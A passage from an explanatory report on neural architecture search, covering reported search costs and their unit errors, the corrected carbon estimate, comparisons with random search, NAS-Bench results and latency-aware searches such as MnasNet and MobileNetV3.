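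However, all of these spaces use cells much like those of DARTS, and the methods' settings do not transfer as easily as the methods themselves. Ye and colleagues set the maximum strength of their penalty to 50 on NAS-Bench-201, 7 on NAS-Bench-1Shot1, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 in the full DARTS space. The method works across a fairly wide range around each value, but the values for CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of 100 between the first space and the last. Someone with a new search space has no table of known accuracies to help choose a value, and trying several would mean running several searches, as RobustDARTS does.

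The difficulty extends beyond DARTS and skip connections. Xie, Chen and colleagues note that in supernets that sample architectures without any trained $\alpha$, the estimated ranking of similarly complex networks can be almost unrelated to their true ranking. *ZO-DARTS++* (2025) still listed unstable results and a preference for skip connections among the problems of DARTS.

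## How far did the cost of a search fall, and what do the figures leave out?

Between 2016 and 2018, the reported computing time for an architecture search fell from 22,400 GPU-days to less than one. The drop is real, but the figures were measured on different chips and cover different parts of the work, and some papers give them in the wrong unit.

The table covers searches on CIFAR-10. It includes one new method, PNAS, which falls between NASNet and ENAS in cost. Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Neural Architecture Search*, introduced it. (This is Chenxi Liu. Hanxiao Liu led the work on DARTS.)

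| Search | Hardware and time | Candidates trained | GPU-days | GPU-hours per candidate | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller, 2016 | 800 K40s, 28 days | 12,800 | 22,400 | 42 | Zoph and colleagues |
| NASNet | 500 P100s, 4 days | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2.4 | Zoph and colleagues |
| AmoebaNet, one run | 450 K40s, about 7 days | 20,000 | 3,150 | 3.8 | Real and colleagues |
| PNAS | – | 1,160 | about 225 | 4.7 | Liu and colleagues (DARTS) |
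| ENAS | One GTX 1080Ti, under 16 hours | One supernet | under 0.7 | – | Pham and colleagues |
| DARTS, first-order, four runs | GTX 1080Ti | Four supernets | 1.5 | – | Liu and colleagues (DARTS) |
| DARTS, second-order, four runs | GTX 1080Ti | Four supernets | 4 | – | Liu and colleagues (DARTS) |

Searches for recurrent cells on Penn Treebank followed the same trend. The DARTS paper lists the 2016 search at 10,000 CPU-days. ENAS took about 10 hours on one GPU, and a single DARTS run took 6 hours.

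### Conflicting figures

The NASNet paper gives search costs in the wrong unit. In a footnote, Zoph and colleagues multiply 800 GPUs by 28 days for the 2016 search and 500 GPUs by 4 days for their own, and call the results 22,400 and 2,000 "GPU-hours". Those figures are GPU-days, and the totals in GPU-hours are 537,600 and 48,000. At 2,000 GPU-hours, each of the 20,000 candidates would have trained for only six minutes. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) contains the same mistake for AmoebaNet, listing "3,150 GPU hours" for a search that ran on 450 GPUs for about a week.

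The NASNet footnote also estimates that the new search was about seven times more efficient than the old one. That is the ratio of 28 days to 4, which does not account for the smaller number of GPUs. In GPU-days, the ratio is 11.2.

Sources disagree about how long the 2016 search took. White and colleagues say two weeks, which would halve the total to 11,200 GPU-days. Zoph and Le's 2016 paper gives the number of GPUs but no running time. The 28-day figure is more credible because it comes from the NASNet paper, which Zoph and Le co-wrote. But it is unclear whether the 28 days cover one of their three CIFAR-10 searches or all of them. If they cover three searches of 12,800 networks each, each candidate took an average of 14 GPU-hours, not 42.

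In the ENAS paper, Pham and colleagues put NASNet's search at 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours (1,350 to 1,800 GPU-days). They used the right unit but assumed 450 GPUs running for three to four days, while the NASNet paper gives 500 GPUs in its main text and 450 in its appendix. The difference hardly affects the comparison with ENAS, which used 2,000 to 3,000 times less GPU time depending on the figure chosen, though Pham and colleagues claimed only "more than 1000x".

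The PNAS figure of 225 GPU-days is the least certain. It comes from a table in the DARTS paper and is exactly one-eighth of 1,800 GPU-days. Liu, Zoph and colleagues report that PNAS was eight times faster than NASNet's method in total compute, so the figure may be a calculation from that ratio rather than a measurement.

### Where the savings came from

Each candidate took 42 GPU-hours in the 2016 search and 2.4 in NASNet's, but NASNet also used faster chips. AmoebaNet's search ran on the same K40 chips as the 2016 search but, like NASNet's, trained small networks made of cells. It took 3.8 GPU-hours per candidate, an 11-fold reduction without faster chips. Training for 25 epochs instead of 50 explains a factor of 2, and the remaining factor of 5.6 probably comes mostly from the smaller networks.

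AmoebaNet's candidates each took 1.6 times as much GPU time as NASNet's. They trained for 25 epochs instead of 20, which explains a factor of 1.25. NASNet's faster P100 chips and shallower candidates together account for only the remaining factor of about 1.3. This rough calculation suggests that the easier proxy task saved far more GPU time than the new hardware did, assuming that the 28 days are right and that all the GPUs were busy throughout.

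**Fewer candidates.** NASNet's search actually trained more networks than the 2016 search. PNAS cut the number to 1,160 by building cells up from simple to complex:

1. Train all 136 distinct cells that have a single block.
2. Fit a predictor, a small model that estimates a cell's accuracy from its description.
3. Extend the current cells by one block in every possible way.
4. Use the predictor to rank the larger cells, and train the best 256.
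5. Update the predictor with the results, and repeat from step 3 until the cells have five blocks.

At the second stage there are up to 147,456 descriptions of two-block cells, far too many to train. The predictor has to rank them after being trained only on one-block cells, and it does so poorly. In one version, the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.94 for the one-block cells used to fit it but only 0.11 for two-block cells. (A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones.) Once the predictor had been trained on two-block cells, the correlation for three-block cells was 0.45. PNAS can tolerate such errors because it trains 256 cells at each stage instead of relying on the predictor to pick a single winner.

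NASNet's search trained 17 times as many candidates as PNAS. But when Liu, Zoph and colleagues ran both methods in the same search space, NASNet's method needed at most five times as many, so PNAS's predictor explains only part of the 17-fold difference.

PNAS also searched a much smaller space than NASNet. It removed five of NASNet's 13 operations, dropped the option to concatenate results within a block, and searched for one cell instead of two. By its own estimate, this left about 10¹² distinct cells, against 10²⁸ possibilities in NASNet's space. PNAS removed these options because NASNet's search had never used them, so it benefited from an earlier search of about 2,000 GPU-days that its own total does not include.

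Sharing weights between candidates produced the largest saving. NASNet trained 20,000 candidates for 20 epochs each, or 400,000 passes through the training images. ENAS trained one set of shared weights for 310 passes, about 1,300 times fewer. The total cost fell by a factor of up to 3,000, so the newer chip, the smaller search space and all other differences account for a factor of only about 2.3.

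ENAS had already cut search time to less than one GPU-day before DARTS, using a controller trained by reinforcement learning, though Liu and colleagues attribute the low compute use of DARTS to gradient-based search. On the same model of GPU that ENAS used, a second-order DARTS run takes a day and a first-order run about nine hours. DARTS needs only 50 epochs per run, but each second-order epoch takes 29 minutes, compared with about 3 for ENAS, partly because DARTS runs every operation at every step.

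Gradient-based search may still give a better result for the same compute. Liu and colleagues ran ENAS eight times, using 4 GPU-days in total, and selected a cell in the same way as for DARTS. That cell had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.91%, compared with 2.76% for four second-order DARTS runs, which also took 4 GPU-days in total.

### What the totals leave out

The 4 GPU-days for DARTS cover only the search. The DARTS paper gives enough detail to add up most of the other costs:

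| Stage | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| Four second-order searches | 4 |
| Training the four resulting cells briefly to pick one | 1 |
| Training the final CIFAR-10 network once | 1.5 |
| Nine more training runs to measure the variation | 13.5 |
| Training the ImageNet network | 12 |
| Total | 32 |

The search is one-eighth of the total. Producing only a CIFAR-10 network requires just the first three rows, which add up to 6.5 GPU-days. On Penn Treebank, the search took 1 GPU-day, selection took another, and the final training took 3.

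The figures for the larger searches leave out more. NASNet's search ended with full training of the best 250 candidates, which seems to fall outside the four days. If each took 1.5 GPU-days, as the final DARTS network did, this added 375 GPU-days. Zoph and colleagues also describe NASNet-A, B and C as the products of their "best three searches", so they ran at least three. At 2,000 GPU-days each, three searches would take 6,000, although the details of the search spaces differed.

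The 3,150 GPU-days for AmoebaNet cover one run. Real and colleagues ran 15, five for each of the three methods they compared, for a total of 47,250 GPU-days, or 129 years on a single GPU. Most of that time went to comparing the methods fairly rather than finding one good network. But they chose AmoebaNet-A because it had the highest validation accuracy of the evolved architectures. If they chose it from all five evolutionary runs, finding it took 15,750 GPU-days.

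They then enlarged the best 20 networks from each experiment and trained them for 600 epochs, for a total of 300 long training runs. Before the main experiments, they had also tried five settings for evolution and eight learning rates for reinforcement learning. They left these tuning runs out of their plots to avoid selection bias, and the figure of 47,250 GPU-days also excludes them.

Failed experiments are harder to count. Zoph and colleagues do not report how much compute their small preliminary experiments used. Another activation function barely helped, and ordinary dropout, which disables random parts of a network, made the results worse. Disabling whole paths through the cell did not help much until they increased the rate of disabling during training.

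GPU-days exclude the human work of designing NASNet's search space, much of which later researchers reused. DARTS, for example, keeps the two kinds of cell and also applies each separable convolution twice. A search can finish in a day on one GPU partly because other people had already found a space in which good networks are easy to find.

### Cheaper ways to judge a candidate

White and colleagues describe several methods besides weight sharing that avoid full training and make evolution and Bayesian optimization practical for many users.

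Successive halving trains many networks briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. Suppose 64 networks train for 5 epochs, the best 32 continue to 10, the best 16 to 20 and the best 8 to 40. This takes 800 epochs in total, while training all 64 for 40 epochs would take 2,560. A network that learns slowly at first may be dropped before it can catch up. Hyperband reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with different amounts of initial training.

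Another method, learning curve extrapolation, trains a network partway and predicts its final accuracy from its progress. Weight inheritance starts a new candidate with the trained weights of a similar network. It suits evolutionary searches because a child network usually differs from its parent in only one or two places.

#### Scoring untrained networks

Zero-cost proxies score an untrained network with random initial weights, usually by running one small batch of images through it. The search assumes that networks with higher scores will be more accurate after training. Scoring a network often takes less than five seconds. At five seconds each, one GPU could score NASNet's 20,000 candidates in about 28 hours. That is about 1,700 times faster than training them for 20 epochs, but still longer than the whole ENAS search.

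The first such proxy, from 2021, relies on the fact that a network with simple nonlinear functions divides its possible inputs into regions and acts as a linear formula within each one. It scores how well the network separates these regions, because a network that responds differently to different images from the start should learn to tell them apart more easily.

Another proxy, synflow, needs no images. It follows every path from the input to the output, multiplies the sizes of the weights along the path and adds up the results:

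$$S = \sum_{\text{paths } p} \; \prod_{w \in p} |w|$$

A network with one input, two hidden units and one output has two paths. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.4 on one path and −0.2 and 0.3 on the other, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + |−0.2| × 0.3 = 0.26. Adding a third hidden unit with weights 0.3 and 0.5 raises the score to 0.41. If the existing weights stay the same, an extra path can never lower the score, so the score can rise just because the network is larger.

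By 2022, according to White and colleagues, tests had shown that counting a network's weights or arithmetic operations was "surprisingly competitive" with the leading proxies. Larger networks are often more accurate, so a proxy that favors them can look useful even if it measures nothing about how a network's parts are connected. The proxies were also unreliable in larger search spaces, and some favored networks with many channels. Researchers found ways to remove such biases.

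White and colleagues therefore recommend treating zero-cost proxies as weak evidence and combining them with other methods. Early studies had successfully added the proxies to Bayesian optimization and supernet searches. A proxy can narrow a large set of candidates with little compute, but the survey's evidence does not support trusting a proxy to pick the best one.

### The carbon estimate

The best-known figure for the cost of architecture search is an estimate of carbon emissions. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell et al., 2019) estimated that the search Google researchers used to find the Evolved Transformer, a variant of the transformer, emitted the equivalent of 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide. The estimate became famous through a comparison with the lifetime emissions of five American cars.

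Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculated that the estimate was 18.7 times too high because it overlooked the proxy task. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each candidate was the size of Transformer Big, the larger standard version, and trained with a batch size of 32,768. The search actually used the smaller Transformer Base, which reduced the computation per training step by a factor of 2.3, and a batch size of 4,096, which reduced it by another factor of 8, for the same number of steps. The corrected estimate is about 15 tonnes of emissions, or roughly a quarter of one car's lifetime emissions.

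They also calculated the search's emissions in Google's own data center, on the actual hardware used. This lowers the figure by about another factor of five, to 3.2 tonnes, or 1/88 of the original estimate. Only the factor of 18.7 was a mistake by Strubell and colleagues, who had set out to estimate emissions for P100 chips in an average American data center. The rest comes from the difference between that setup and Google's data center and hardware.

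Two years after the correction, *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of emissions from machine learning, still repeated the original figure of 284 tonnes and the comparison with five cars in its review of earlier work. It describes the figure as the emissions from training and fine-tuning a large transformer with architecture search. This wording makes it easy to mistake the emissions from a search, which is done once, for those from training a model, which recur with every training run.

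A search can also reduce later emissions if it finds a more efficient network. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), Patterson and colleagues report that the Evolved Transformer matched the original transformer's quality and was about 1.3 times faster. Primer, found by a different search in 2021, was 4.2 times faster than the original. If emissions are proportional to running time, the Evolved Transformer saves 23% on each training run and Primer saves 76%. A search that emits as much as 100 training runs of the original would offset its own emissions after about 430 training runs with the Evolved Transformer, or 130 with Primer.

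Whether that happens depends on how many people adopt the new network. Other changes can save much more. Patterson and colleagues calculate that following the best practices of 2019 cut emissions 65-fold compared with training the original transformer two years earlier. The Evolved Transformer contributed a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of 50 came from changes outside the architecture, including the data center's location, which affected emissions more than the researchers expected.

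## Does a search beat random choice, and how much does the human-made search space decide?

A search strategy is worth using only if it finds better networks than random choice in the same search space with the same compute. Zoph and Le, the inventors of NAS, made an early comparison on Penn Treebank, and their controller found better cells than random search. In NASNet's search space, the controller led random search by just over one percentage point after 20 epochs of training. Zoph and Le still warned that random search, though simple, is often hard to beat.

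The papers that followed tested search against random choice less thoroughly. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, point out that Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with just one random architecture. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 8 random architectures on Penn Treebank and the best of 24 on CIFAR-10.

### Random search with a fair budget

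Li and Talwalkar tested two kinds of random search in the DARTS search spaces, using about as much compute as DARTS. One is a version of successive halving that trains each architecture for one epoch, then repeatedly keeps the best quarter and trains those for longer, up to 300 epochs. On CIFAR-10 this took an average of 19 minutes of GPU time per architecture instead of four hours, so the search could try more than 700 architectures in 9 GPU-days.

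The other kind of random search is much like ENAS without the controller. It trains the shared weights on random architectures, uses them to score thousands more, and keeps the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this search four times, retrained the best architecture from each run, and picked one of the four, as was done for DARTS.

| Method | Penn Treebank test perplexity | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
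| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 2.89% |
| ENAS, rerun by Liu and colleagues | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS (second-order), published | 55.7 | 2.76 ± 0.09% |
| DARTS (second-order), rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 ± 0.12% |
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29 ± 0.15% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 ± 0.13% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 ± 0.08% |

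Early stopping alone removed much of DARTS's apparent advantage over random search. It narrowed the gap between random search and the published DARTS result from 3.7 to 0.7 perplexity points on Penn Treebank, and from 0.53 to 0.27 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

Li and Talwalkar also claim that random search with early stopping does at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, this claim compares the best of ten training runs, 2.85%, with ENAS's published 2.89%. The average of the ten was worse than ENAS's result. On Penn Treebank the two are almost level, at least by the published perplexity of 56.3 that Li and Talwalkar cite for ENAS. (Another version of the ENAS paper gives 55.8.)

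Random search with shared weights came close to DARTS on CIFAR-10 and slightly beat it on Penn Treebank, but only after tuning. With DARTS's own settings, four random searches on CIFAR-10 led to an average error of 3.45%, against 2.94% for the rerun of DARTS. Longer training, tighter limits on the gradients, more candidates and a wider supernet lowered the average to 3.03%. Li and Talwalkar chose the final architecture by its test error, so the 2.85% in the table is probably slightly optimistic. Luck also affected the results. Five more runs with other random seeds had errors between 2.86% and 3.00%, and a second run on Penn Treebank had a worse perplexity of 56.5.

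Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce ENAS's result on Penn Treebank, even when they trained the published cell with the published code. Their rerun of DARTS came close to the original scores. DARTS picks the best of four cells by their error after 100 epochs, but in the rerun the cell with the lowest error at that point had the highest after 600. They also checked 12 papers that had introduced NAS methods at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2018. Six came with code for the search, but none with the random seeds needed to repeat it exactly.

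### One random architecture instead of a search

Another test is to compare a search with random choice. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO ten times each. NAO trains a network to predict accuracy from an architecture's description, then adjusts the description to raise the predicted accuracy. The researchers also drew ten architectures at random from the same space and trained them in the same way.

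On Penn Treebank, the random architectures averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1. ENAS did slightly better (59.9), while DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0) did worse. On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged 96.4% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for DARTS, 96.8% for ENAS and 96.9% for NAO.

Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods significantly outperforms random sampling. Their statistical tests support this for Penn Treebank but not for CIFAR-10. If ENAS had no advantage on CIFAR-10, a gap as large as the one they measured would arise only about 1% of the time, and NAO's gap would be rarer still. ENAS and NAO did help on CIFAR-10, but by less than half a percentage point.

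Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, made a similar comparison with eight methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight random architectures and eight that the method had found, then calculated the relative improvement:

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_m - \text{Acc}_r}{\text{Acc}_r}$$

Here $\text{Acc}_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and $\text{Acc}_r$ is that of the random ones. If these are 97.3% and 97.0%, the improvement is 0.31%.

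In 13 of the 40 cases, the searched architectures did worse than the random ones. Only P-DARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat random architectures on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the methods' developers had tuned their settings, the margins over random ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%. On the other four datasets, they ranged from −3.44% to 2.87%.

### Benchmarks with every answer known

In a small enough search space, researchers can train every architecture once and publish the results as a table. A search can then look up each accuracy instead of training the network, so it is practical to repeat the search hundreds of times and see how far each result falls short of the best architecture in the space.

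Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) built the first large table of this kind, *NAS-Bench-101*. It covers about 423,000 cells, each with up to seven nodes and nine connections, and with operations chosen from a set of three. They trained every cell three times on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths, about five million training runs in total. This took more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

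They then ran each search strategy 500 times, giving each run enough simulated time to train about 5,000 architectures. The evolutionary algorithm behind AmoebaNet and two forms of Bayesian optimization, SMAC and BOHB, performed best. They pulled ahead of random search after about 25 architectures, reached its final performance about five times faster, and kept improving. Reinforcement learning also beat random search but improved much more slowly. A third form of Bayesian optimization, TPE, did no better than random search.

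Evolution has an advantage in this space because similar cells tend to have similar accuracy. A random draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding one of the very best cells, but more than a third of the space lies within six small changes of one. Removing the oldest network from the population also worked better than removing the worst, which supports the rule Real and colleagues had introduced.

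NAS-Bench-101 limits the number of connections in a cell, so methods that share weights can't run on it directly. Dong and Yang (2020) therefore built *NAS-Bench-201*, a smaller table with no such limit. Each cell has six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. They trained all of these on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels.

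Every method in the table below searched only on CIFAR-10. The other two columns give the accuracy of the same cells after training on the other datasets. Dong and Yang ran two versions of each weight-sharing method, and the table gives whichever did better on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Shares weights? | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | No | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
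| REINFORCE | No | 93.85% | 71.71% | 45.24% |
| Random search | No | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| BOHB | No | 93.61% | 70.85% | 44.42% |
| GDAS | Yes | 93.61% | 70.70% | 41.71% |
| Random search | Yes | 87.66% | 58.33% | 31.14% |
| DARTS and ENAS | Yes | 54.30% | 15.61% | 16.32% |
| ResNet, hand-designed | – | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Best possible | – | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

Evolution closed about a third of the gap between random search and the best possible cell on all three datasets. With 500 runs of each method, the difference is not due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation between runs. If results follow a bell curve, one random search would beat one evolutionary search on CIFAR-10 about a third of the time. ResNet's cell, which needed no search, did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than the average result of any method.

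Both tables are still in use. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on Bayesian optimization, uses them as test problems.

### How shared weights mix up the ranking

On NAS-Bench-201, random search did much worse when it scored candidates with shared weights than when it trained each one briefly. Dong and Yang, who created the benchmark, caution that some methods' settings may not suit its search space. But Yu and colleagues found that scoring with shared weights often ranks architectures in the wrong order, which is a more basic problem.

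They measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same items pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Take five networks:

| Network | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after full training | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% | 91% |
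| Accuracy with shared weights | 70% | 68% | 72% | 55% | 60% |

The lower accuracies in the second row don't matter by themselves, because the search only needs the order. Five networks form ten pairs. The two rows order three pairs differently (A and C, B and C, and D and E) and the other seven the same way, so tau is (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. A search that ranks networks by their accuracy with shared weights would pick C, which is actually the third best.

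If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2. A tau of 0.4 therefore means 70% agreement, and a tau of 0 means 50%, the level expected by chance.

Yu and colleagues first tested a space of 32 recurrent cells. They trained each cell separately ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings from ten supernets. The average tau was −0.004, meaning there was almost no correlation. For image networks, they used cells from NAS-Bench-101. Tau fell steadily from 0.441 for cells with three nodes to 0.195 for cells with seven, so the share of pairs ranked in the same order fell from 72% to 60%. Supernet rankings seem to become less reliable as more architectures share each weight.

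The supernets in this experiment trained on uniformly sampled architectures, as Guo and colleagues had recommended, so giving every architecture the same chance of training does not solve the problem. The training method may still matter. Yu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bender and others that found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 with a supernet that randomly dropped paths during training, although that study checked only a small sample of architectures.

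ENAS and NAO both performed better when the shared-weight scores were replaced with true accuracies from the NAS-Bench-101 table. ENAS's average accuracy rose from 91.83% to 93.54%, and its chance of beating random search on the same budget rose from 7% to 90%. NAO's chance rose from 62% to 92%. Both strategies could therefore learn which architectures were good if given accurate scores.

Even full training doesn't give a perfectly stable ranking. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures from the DARTS space twice, changing only the random seed, and the two rankings had a tau of 0.48. When they changed the number of cells instead, tau was 0.54. They take the second result as evidence that an architecture's rank depends on the network's depth, which would make searching with a shallow network misleading. But changing the seed alone disturbed the ranking at least as much, so noise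 could explain the second result.

### The training recipe and the search space

Rankings of architectures in the DARTS search space change easily because their accuracies are nearly the same. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from this space with the usual DARTS training procedure. The architectures averaged 97.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points and a range of 96.18% to 97.56%.

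The choice of operations mattered little. Yang and colleagues replaced the DARTS operations with a deliberately poor set, including ordinary convolutions as large as 11×11, and trained 56 random architectures from the new space. Accuracies fell by only 0.18 points. They conclude that the hand-designed structure of the cells and the way they are stacked contribute more than the operations.

The training recipe had a much larger effect. The simplest recipe was 600 epochs with no extras. The most elaborate was 1,500 epochs with cutout, automatically chosen image distortions, random disabling of paths, an extra classifier partway through the network, and more channels.

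| Change, measured on CIFAR-10 | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simplest to most elaborate training recipe | More than 3 points |
| Worst to best of 214 random architectures | 1.38 points |
| Random sampling to search, largest gain among eight methods | 0.69 points |
| Poor operations to DARTS operations | 0.18 points |
| One random seed to another, same architecture | 0.13 points on average |

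With the most elaborate training recipe, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. The extra channels make the network larger, so part of the 3-point gain comes from size rather than training. A hand-designed ResNet-50 improved in much the same way with these recipes, so the gains do not depend on a searched architecture.

The same is true for text. Li and Talwalkar report that automatically tuning only the training settings of a hand-designed LSTM lowered its perplexity on Penn Treebank from 57.3 to 56.3, which matches ENAS's published result.

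### Where the search strategy matters more

Yu and colleagues note that people may have narrowed the DARTS space so much that almost any architecture in it works well, so a tie with random choice there does not prove that search strategies are useless. Yang and colleagues therefore call for wider spaces that contain bad networks as well as good ones.

Evidence supports the view that search strategy matters more in wider spaces. On NAS-Bench-101, accuracies have a standard deviation of 5.84 points, about 25 times as large as in the DARTS space, and the better strategies clearly beat random search. Ying and colleagues also compared evolution with random search on a subset of 64,500 cells, and the two methods ranked in the same order as on the full table. They suggest that their findings may hold in larger spaces, though even the full table is tiny compared with NASNet's space.

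Less familiar tasks also reveal differences between methods, but these don't always favor search. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the methods' largest gains and largest losses relative to random sampling both came on datasets other than CIFAR-10.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang, So and Le, 2020) tried to remove most of the human-made parts. Its candidates are short programs instead of networks. Each program has three functions, which set up the memory, predict a label and learn from an example. All three start empty. An evolutionary algorithm adds, removes and changes instructions, using a list of about 65 basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. The list contains no layers or backpropagation.

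The search rediscovered linear models and then two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation. On tasks made from CIFAR-10, it then found several newer techniques, including rescaling gradients and averaging the weights over training. With few training examples, it added noise in a way that resembles dropout.

These were very small problems. Each task was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, using images reduced to at most 256 numbers. On new tasks, the best evolved program classified about 84% of images correctly, compared with about 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network.

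Accurate programs in this space can be as rare as one in 10¹², so random search has little chance on the harder tasks. Evolution's advantage over random search grew as the tasks became harder. People still chose the list of operations, the three functions and the tasks, but they left far more to the search than in NASNet or DARTS.

Most searches still start from parts people chose. In *PhaseNAS* (2025), language models propose the architectures, but every component must come from a predefined set. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) instead has an agent draft the search space and uses random search as a control.

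### How the credit divides

With the usual training recipe on CIFAR-10, the average random architecture in the DARTS search space has an error of 2.97%, and the one DARTS selected has an error of 2.76%. The search therefore accounts for 0.21 percentage points of the accuracy, and the human-designed space and recipe account for the rest. If the accuracies of random architectures follow a bell curve, the DARTS network would beat about four out of five of them.

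The search strategy contributed more on NAS-Bench-101, where the average cell has an accuracy of 90.93% and ENAS reached 93.54% when its candidates were scored accurately. Even there, random search would have produced part of that gain. In AutoML-Zero, finding a working program at all depended mostly on the evolutionary algorithm, but the programs it found could solve only very simple tasks. The image networks with the best published accuracy came from search spaces where people had already made most of the design decisions.

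## Did searched architectures replace hand-designed ones?

Most searched networks that came into wide use are small image networks, many of them for phones. In language models, people designed the transformer and most of what followed it, while searches have mainly adjusted or trimmed existing designs.

### Accuracy and speed in one score

NASNet's search rewarded only accuracy, and the network it found was slow. On a Google Pixel 1 phone, it took 183 milliseconds per image, compared with 113 for MobileNetV1, a hand-designed network. The two networks use about the same number of multiply-adds, so counting operations is a poor guide to speed.

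In *MnasNet* (2018), Tan, Chen and colleagues at Google timed every candidate on a real phone and built the result into the reward:

$$R(m) = \text{ACC}(m) \times \left[\frac{\text{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{w}$$

Here $\text{ACC}(m)$ is the accuracy of network $m$, $\text{LAT}(m)$ is its latency, $T$ is the target latency of 75 milliseconds, and $w$ is −0.07. They chose this value because doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by a relative 5% or so. Doubling the latency multiplies the reward by $2^{-0.07}$, or 0.953, which almost exactly cancels a 5% gain.

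The formula gives these rewards for two networks at their final accuracies:

| | MobileNetV2 | NASNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet top-1 accuracy | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Latency on the phone | 75 ms | 183 ms |
| Latency divided by target | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| That ratio to the power −0.07 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Reward | 0.720 | 0.695 |

NASNet-A is more accurate but scores lower. At its current speed, it would need an accuracy of 76.6% to earn an equal score. A stricter formula, which divides accuracy by the ratio of actual to target latency for any network slower than the target, would cut NASNet-A's reward to 0.303. Tan, Chen and colleagues preferred the gentler penalty because they wanted one search to produce several good trade-offs between accuracy and speed.

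MnasNet uses the same type of controller as NASNet, but it divides the network into blocks instead of repeating the same cells. The search chooses the operation, filter size, width and number of layers separately for each block, and all layers within a block are alike. With five blocks, three layers per block and 432 options for each block, there are 432⁵ (about 10¹³) possible networks. Choosing every layer separately would give about 10³⁹. The options for width and depth are small adjustments to the hand-designed MobileNetV2, such as one layer more or fewer.

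The MnasNet search trained about 8,000 candidates for five epochs each on ImageNet, which took 4.5 days on 64 Google TPUv2 devices. The best-known result, MnasNet-A1, reached 75.2% accuracy at 78 milliseconds, 3.2 points above MobileNetV2 at nearly the same speed. Part of that gain came from squeeze-and-excitation, a hand-designed module that strengthens some channels and weakens others depending on the image. Without this module in the search space, accuracy was 74.5%.

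### MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet

Google's next phone network combined search with much manual work. In *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019), Howard, Sandler and colleagues started the large version from MnasNet-A1, because their own search in the same space gave similar results. For the small version they ran a new search with $w$ set to −0.15, because accuracy changes faster with latency in small networks. With this setting, a network that takes twice as long has to be about 11% more accurate to get the same reward.

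A second algorithm, NetAdapt, then trimmed both networks layer by layer. At each step it generates slightly faster versions, trains each briefly, and keeps the one that loses the least accuracy for the time it saves. It stops when the network reaches the target latency.

The last changes lay outside the search space. Howard, Sandler and colleagues rearranged the final layers, which saved 7 milliseconds, and halved the number of filters in the first layer, which saved another 2. They also replaced an activation function called swish, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, with a version that phones can calculate more cheaply:

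$$\text{h-swish}(x) = x \cdot \frac{\min(\max(x + 3,\, 0),\, 6)}{6}$$

MobileNetV3-Large has the same accuracy as MnasNet-A1, 75.2%, but takes 51 milliseconds instead of 71 in the MobileNetV3 paper's measurements. The changes to the first and last layers account for nearly half of that saving.

Researchers in other fields used the finished network without running their own search. *Efficient Deep Learning Architectures for Fast Identification of Bacterial Strains* (2021) starts from its published weights to identify bacterial strains, and *Streamlined Lensed Quasar Identification in Multiband Images via Ensemble Networks* (2023) uses it to look for quasars whose light a galaxy has bent.

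EfficientNet is a family of eight networks, B0 to B7, of which a search designed only the smallest. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched MnasNet's space for B0 with the same kind of reward, but put the number of arithmetic operations in place of latency because they had no particular device in mind. They then enlarged B0 with a rule they had devised themselves:

$$\text{depth} = \alpha^{\phi}, \qquad \text{width} = \beta^{\phi}, \qquad \text{resolution} = \gamma^{\phi}, \qquad \alpha\beta^2\gamma^2 \approx 2$$

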